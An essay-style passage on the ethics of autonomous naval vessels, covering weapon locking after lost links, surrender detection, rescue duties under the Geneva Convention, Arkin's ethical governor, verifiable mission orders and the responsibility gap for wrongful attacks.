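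The gun is exempt from senior review only if an operator supervises it, so when the boat has no link to its operator, the navy should lock the gun unless senior officials have approved unsupervised use. A drone may then destroy a boat that could have shot it down. Since nobody is aboard, a navy can accept that loss more easily than a mistaken attack on a rescue helicopter.

Carrying weapons also changes where the boat should go when it loses contact. The unarmed boat could wait for ten minutes and then return to port. If an armed boat waits, an enemy might capture it with a working missile aboard, and port authorities may not want it to arrive unsupervised among ferries. It would do better to lock its weapons and go to a guarded meeting point at sea. When the link returns, the weapons should stay locked until an operator has checked the boat's position, its condition and its record of the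 time it was out of contact.

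## Trust in ethical behaviour and who answers for it

The armed patrol boat in that example could follow every rule, locking its weapons and keeping its records, and still sail past a life raft. Most sailors would be ashamed of a crew that did the same.

Ethical behaviour at sea includes duties to help as well as limits on harm. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When robots rule the waves*, trace these duties to the danger of the sea. Anyone who sails may one day need rescuing, so sailors have long expected help even from enemies. They also warn that a lawful act can still be wrong.

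### Fishing boats, surrenders and hospital ships

Sparrow and Lucas think it is easier to tell combatants from civilians at sea than on land, because there are fewer vessels and because radar and sonar are fairly good at separating warships from civilian ones. It is easiest underwater, where few civilian submarines resemble military ones.

The argument is convincing for a frigate in mid-ocean but not for a small minelayer near a fishing port. Suppose 200 fishing boats and two minelayers are at sea, and the software classifies 99% of each correctly. It would label about two fishing boats as minelayers, along with the two real ones, so about half of its targets would be innocent.

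Even perfect recognition would not settle whether to attack. A correctly identified minelayer might be alongside a ferry with 300 people aboard. Whether the harm to the passengers would be disproportionate depends on what the mines threaten and whether there will be another chance to stop them, neither of which can be seen in the image. Sparrow and Lucas add that ethics, unlike the usual reading of the law, also gives weight to the lives of enemy sailors. Sparrow doubted that computers would ever make such judgements well, while Lucas thought they might eventually do better than people. AI has improved so much since 2016 that neither forecast should carry much weight without new tests.

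A ship that has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. Ships can signal surrender with flags, lights and changes in behaviour, all of which software might misread. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon. Software could detect a beacon much more easily than a white flag in heavy spray, but a burning ship may have no power to transmit, and an enemy could fake the signal. A navy can accept the risk of having a USV treat a doubtful surrender as genuine, because it would lose a boat and not a crew if the surrender were false. A badly damaged ship that can no longer fight may be unable to signal at all, and Sparrow and Lucas argue that attacking it would be morally wrong even if it were legal.

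What a USV must be able to detect depends partly on whether it counts as a weapon or a vessel. Sparrow and Lucas argue that if a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas a crew that fires on a ship that has clearly surrendered commits a war crime. If a USV is a weapon, its commander need only judge the situation at launch. If it is a vessel, it must be able to detect a surrender just before it attacks. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that a judgement at launch is enough when days pass before the attack, and a USV on a long patrol seems much more like a ship than a torpedo.

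Forces must also take all feasible precautions before attacking, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker. A USV has no crew to lose, so it could go closer, send a warning and wait for a reply. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a UUV might have to surface, use active sonar or even wait for a person's permission, which would rule out fully autonomous attacks. The main objection is that losing the vehicle could endanger sailors who depend on it. This objection is strong for a UUV screening a carrier but weak for a patrol boat checking suspicious small craft.

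### Rescue with nobody aboard

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to find and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) point out in *Naval robots and rescue* that if the only vehicle nearby has no way to help, there may be no possible measures to take, so navies could abandon survivors without breaking the rule.

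On 4 March 2026 the submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka, and the ship reportedly sank within two to three minutes (*Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare*, Just Security, 2026). At least 87 sailors died, and Sri Lanka said it had rescued 32 (Kraska, *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, 2026). Kraska considers the attack lawful, but Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told Newsday (2026) that its lawfulness was "only the start of the analysis", because the duty to survivors begins afterwards.

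University of Western Australia's *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* explains that this duty applies only as far as military circumstances permit. An opinion article in 19FortyFive argues that the United States met it by notifying Sri Lanka, since surfacing near another Iranian warship would have put the submarine at too much risk. The 19FortyFive article says the American notice started the rescue, while Just Security says the Dena's own distress call did. The difference matters because a ship that sinks in two minutes may not have time to send a distress call.

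An unmanned vehicle could send such a notice too. Sparrow and colleagues describe three levels of help that designers could provide:

- The vehicle detects that there may be survivors and reports their position.
- It also launches life rafts and other equipment that helps people survive until someone reaches them.
- It takes people aboard, if necessary as prisoners.

Reporting is easy because even a slow link can carry a short message. A UUV that needs to stay hidden could release a buoy that transmits after the vehicle has left. Sparrow and colleagues thought that only very large vehicles could take people aboard, and that even these probably could not do so yet.

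Yet a 24-foot drone boat, the Corsair, rescued two American aviators near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. It carried them to another spot, where a helicopter lifted them out, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. Officials called it their first rescue by drone at sea. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute was surprised, because these boats carry out surveillance and aren't necessarily equipped for rescue. The case shows that size is less of an obstacle than Sparrow and colleagues expected, at least for two people. But an operator piloted the boat remotely, so the rescue provides little evidence about whether software could find swimmers and approach them safely.

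Opponents of a rescue requirement point out that nobody expects torpedoes, mines or cruise missiles to save anyone. They also argue that the duty belongs to people, not to their tools, and that rescue equipment would make a vehicle slower and more expensive. Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo destroys itself when it hits, whereas many unmanned vehicles will survive the attack. A ship's crew may also refuse a rescue that would endanger them, but this excuse is much weaker when nobody is aboard. The case for a requirement is strong for reporting survivors and providing rafts, but weaker for taking enemy sailors aboard, because they might seize the boat.

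In peacetime, a ship's master has the duty to answer a distress call, but a USV has no master aboard. If a USV receives a call from a yacht 10 km away while its link to its operator is down, it could repeat the call on its other radios and, at 20 knots, arrive in 16 minutes to mark the position. An enemy might fake a call to capture the boat. A navy can accept that risk for an unarmed boat, but an armed one should probably relay the call and keep its distance unless an operator decides otherwise.

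### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers have tried to build some of these limits into software. Lucas (2013) thinks they should not try to reproduce human moral reasoning, because it is enough for machines to work reliably, safely and within international law, and such machines are easier to build.

The best-known design is the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. It is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It permits an attack only after four steps:

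- It checks that the target's identity is certain enough, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
- It checks a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
- It checks that the orders positively require an attack on this kind of target.
- It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for a target of that importance.

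Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator with an armed UAV. In one scenario, the UAV found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery. In another, it found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

These scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are correct, but not how often they would be, because the group assumed that accurate recognition would be possible. At sea, the governor would protect a fishing boat that the software had recognised as one, but would let an attack go ahead if the software were 99% sure that the same boat was a minelayer.

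The fourth step has a deeper problem, because it depends on someone correctly judging a target's military importance. The prototype used an invented table with five levels of importance, which allowed little or no harm to civilians at level two and any amount at level five. Someone has to decide whether a minelayer belongs at level two or level four, and the answer may change when a convoy of tankers approaches. The table usefully makes this decision explicit but doesn't show whether it is right. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 articles from 2013 to 2023 and found that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the law of war into software had mostly failed. They also found no practical way to imitate the judgements needed to assess proportionality.

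*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a prototype adviser that addresses the operator's responsibility before a mission, and considers what happens if an operator overrides the system. If an override stops an attack, a navy can lose a target or a boat, but an override that permits a blocked attack can kill people the governor was protecting. Overrides of the second kind should be much harder to use and should always leave a record of who used them.

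### Orders that software can check

In a different approach from the US Naval Postgraduate School, commanders write their limits into the mission itself. The Raytheon-funded *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) divides each mission into phases that can end in success, failure or an exception, such as the violation of an ethical constraint. The orders state what the vehicle does next in each case. People can read the orders, and because they are in a formal language, software can also search them for contradictions before launch.

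Keeping the logic this simple makes it possible to check every outcome, whereas no one could check every image a camera might record. The simulated rescue of a sailor overboard has eight phases. Even if each could end in any of the three ways, there would be only 6,561 combinations, which a computer can check very quickly.

They worked through four scenarios of increasing difficulty and suggested a matching qualification for each, much as sailors qualify for harder jobs.

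| Scenario | What the vehicle must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Help with a rescue near its ship | Basic |
| Drifting lifeboat | Find and track survivors far from the commander | Intermediate |
| Pirate attack | Warn the pirates and use lethal force only if necessary | Advanced |
| Hospital ship decoy | Avoid an attack when an enemy fakes a warship's signals | Operational standard |

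In the last scenario, an enemy makes a warship's electronic signals come from a hospital ship. Vehicles that react immediately to the signals would attack a protected ship, which is a war crime. The ethical constraints require a person to confirm the target before the vehicles use lethal force, so the trick fails. The order of the qualifications is sensible because a vehicle has to show that it can save lives before it is allowed to use lethal force.

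The check proves only that the orders are consistent, not that the vehicle's sensors are right. An order never to attack hospital ships can pass the check, but it is useless if the vehicle can't recognise them. The safeguard against the decoy also needs a link to a person. Without that link, the vehicle should hold its fire whenever its sensor readings conflict, though an enemy could then protect a warship by making it resemble a hospital ship.

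Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can keep ethical control of unmanned vehicles even at long distances and over poor communication links. Their simulations support this for orders that someone has thought through in advance. Their principle that "algorithms cannot replace human responsibility" suggests that they would also want people to stay responsible for orders that no one has thought through.

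### ASIMOV and the attempt to score ethics

If designers build such limits, testers need a way to measure how well they work. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a programme to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, so it may be nearing its end. DARPA does not appear to have published any test results.

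One of the teams, from two universities and Lockheed Martin, explains its method in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and break it down into smaller claims until they can test each one directly. They then run many variations of a mission in simulation. The final score depends on how hard the mission is, what the weapon's design allows and how the weapon behaves.

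The score includes a number for legal compliance. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, one means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would set, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians. The team illustrates the method with the convoy, hospital and taxi from the governor's simulation, but does not score any weapon.

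A score like this could hide the failures that matter most. If ten of 1,000 simulated encounters involve a surrender, a USV that attacks every surrendering ship but handles all the other encounters correctly would still be right 99% of the time. Testers should therefore report each kind of case separately. Real surrenders at sea are rare, so nearly all the evidence would come from simulations. A weapon could do well on simulated white flags but miss a bedsheet hanging from a damaged mast.

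### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in learning machines in 2004, and Sparrow applied the idea to military robots in 2007. Suppose a USV sinks a trawler because of an error nobody predicted. The programmers had warned that the software could make mistakes, and the commander gave a lawful order with no reason to expect this error. Punishing the boat would be pointless. If a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, then it is wrong to use a weapon that leaves nobody answerable.

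One reply places the responsibility on commanders. Sparrow and colleagues describe a version in which the people who order robots into combat remain the real combatants, as if they were operating the robots remotely. This works well for known errors. A commander who sends a boat with a 1% error rate among 200 fishing boats should expect it to pick about two wrong targets, and can't later claim that those errors were unforeseen.

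It works less well for errors that nobody measured, for which designers and testers bear more responsibility. Designers may matter most for rescue. Sparrow and colleagues note that the engineers who decide whether a vehicle carries life rafts have little reason to fear needing one themselves. The table shows who might answer for different failures.

| Failure | Who should answer first | Main difficulty |
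|---|---|---|
| The USV attacks a kind of trawler that it was known to misidentify | The commander who sent it | The commander may not have seen the test results |
| It attacks a kind of trawler that nobody had tested | The officials who approved it | Many people share the decision |
| It can't report survivors | Those who wrote its requirements | They made the choice years earlier |
| An enemy's decoy leads it to attack a hospital ship | The enemy, and whoever allowed attacks without a second check | Investigators need the sensor record |

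Some authors would hold the machine itself responsible, but that would do nothing for the trawler crew's families and would give nobody a reason to take more care next time.

The responsibility gap seems narrower than Sparrow argues. A state can admit fault and pay compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime, as it can when a human crew makes an honest mistake. The bigger practical danger is that so many people share responsibility that each can blame another. A navy can reduce this danger by naming, before each deployment, the person who accepts the known error rates and the one who vouches for the tests.

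### Frightened crews and calm machines

Arkin's main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might behave more ethically than soldiers. A frightened gunner on a patrol boat may fire at an approaching skiff because waiting could get the crew killed. An unmanned boat has no crew to protect, so its designers can have it wait until the intentions of the people in the skiff are clear.

This is a good argument for taking the crew off the boat, but a weaker one for letting software decide. An operator on a ship 50 km away can also wait without being in danger from the skiff. The software should therefore be compared with a remote operator. The software has the advantage when the link is slow or the operator is tired, but the operator may be better at noticing that the men in the skiff are waving for help.

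Fewer errors per encounter might not mean fewer errors overall. If software halved the rate of wrongful attacks but the navy sent out three times as many armed boats because no sailors were at risk, wrongful attacks would rise by 50%. Boats with the same software would also share its weaknesses, whereas panic in one crew doesn't affect the rest of the fleet.

The claim that machines would err less than human crews is also hard to test. To show a very low error rate, testers would need thousands of encounters without a wrongful attack. They would also need a comparable figure for human crews. Without both, the claim is a reasonable hope that remains unproven.

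### The objection from human dignity

Some critics would object even if the machine never made a mistake. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, draws on the foundations of just war theory to explain the intuition that killing by robot is always morally troubling. On this view, even an enemy is owed respect as a person, and killing by an autonomous machine fails to show it because nobody has decided that this person should die.

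This objection is harder to apply to naval war, because crews fight and die together and an attacker normally targets the ship. Nobody aboard the Charlotte considered each of the Dena's sailors individually. If dignity requires that, most attacks on ships violate it, with or without autonomy.

A more modest version requires a person to decide to attack a particular ship. A USV sent to sink a named frigate would meet this requirement, but one that hunts a type of vessel for a week would not. The objection is strongest when the target is a few individuals, such as three people in a skiff or survivors clinging to wreckage. There are good reasons to keep those decisions with people, however accurate the software becomes.

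### Trusting a machine or the people behind it

According to Cools and Maathuis, people can regard such weapons as tools or as moral agents. They only need a tool to be reliable and predictable, but will demand much more of a moral agent before they trust it.

The first view fits today's vehicles better. A sailor who trusts a shipmate expects goodwill as well as competence, and would feel betrayed if the shipmate ignored a cry for help. A USV that passes a life raft has either malfunctioned or done what its designers allowed, and the survivors would be right to blame the navy rather than the vehicle. "Trusting" a USV to behave ethically therefore means relying on it to stay within its limits, and trusting people to set good limits, test them honestly and answer for the results.

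This trust has to extend beyond the fleet. Sparrow and Lucas warn that merchant ships might avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate, even if the chance of a mistaken attack were tiny. Such fear could restrict freedom of navigation as much as a real danger would. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a moored device that launches a torpedo when it detects the sound of an enemy submarine, has caused no great outcry since 1979. But it doesn't threaten surface ships, and it had not killed any civilians when Sparrow and Lucas wrote. They expect opinion could change dramatically after the first attack on a passenger ship.

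Attitude surveys offer little guidance so far. Cools and Maathuis cite studies in which more than 70% of people had either neutral or no confidence in AI systems. That figure combines indifference with distrust and covers AI in general, so it doesn't show what naval officers or fishing crews think of an armed USV.

A fishing crew can't inspect the software of a USV that approaches at night, but it can learn whether the navy admitted earlier mistakes, released the records, paid the families and withdrew the boats until it had fixed the fault.
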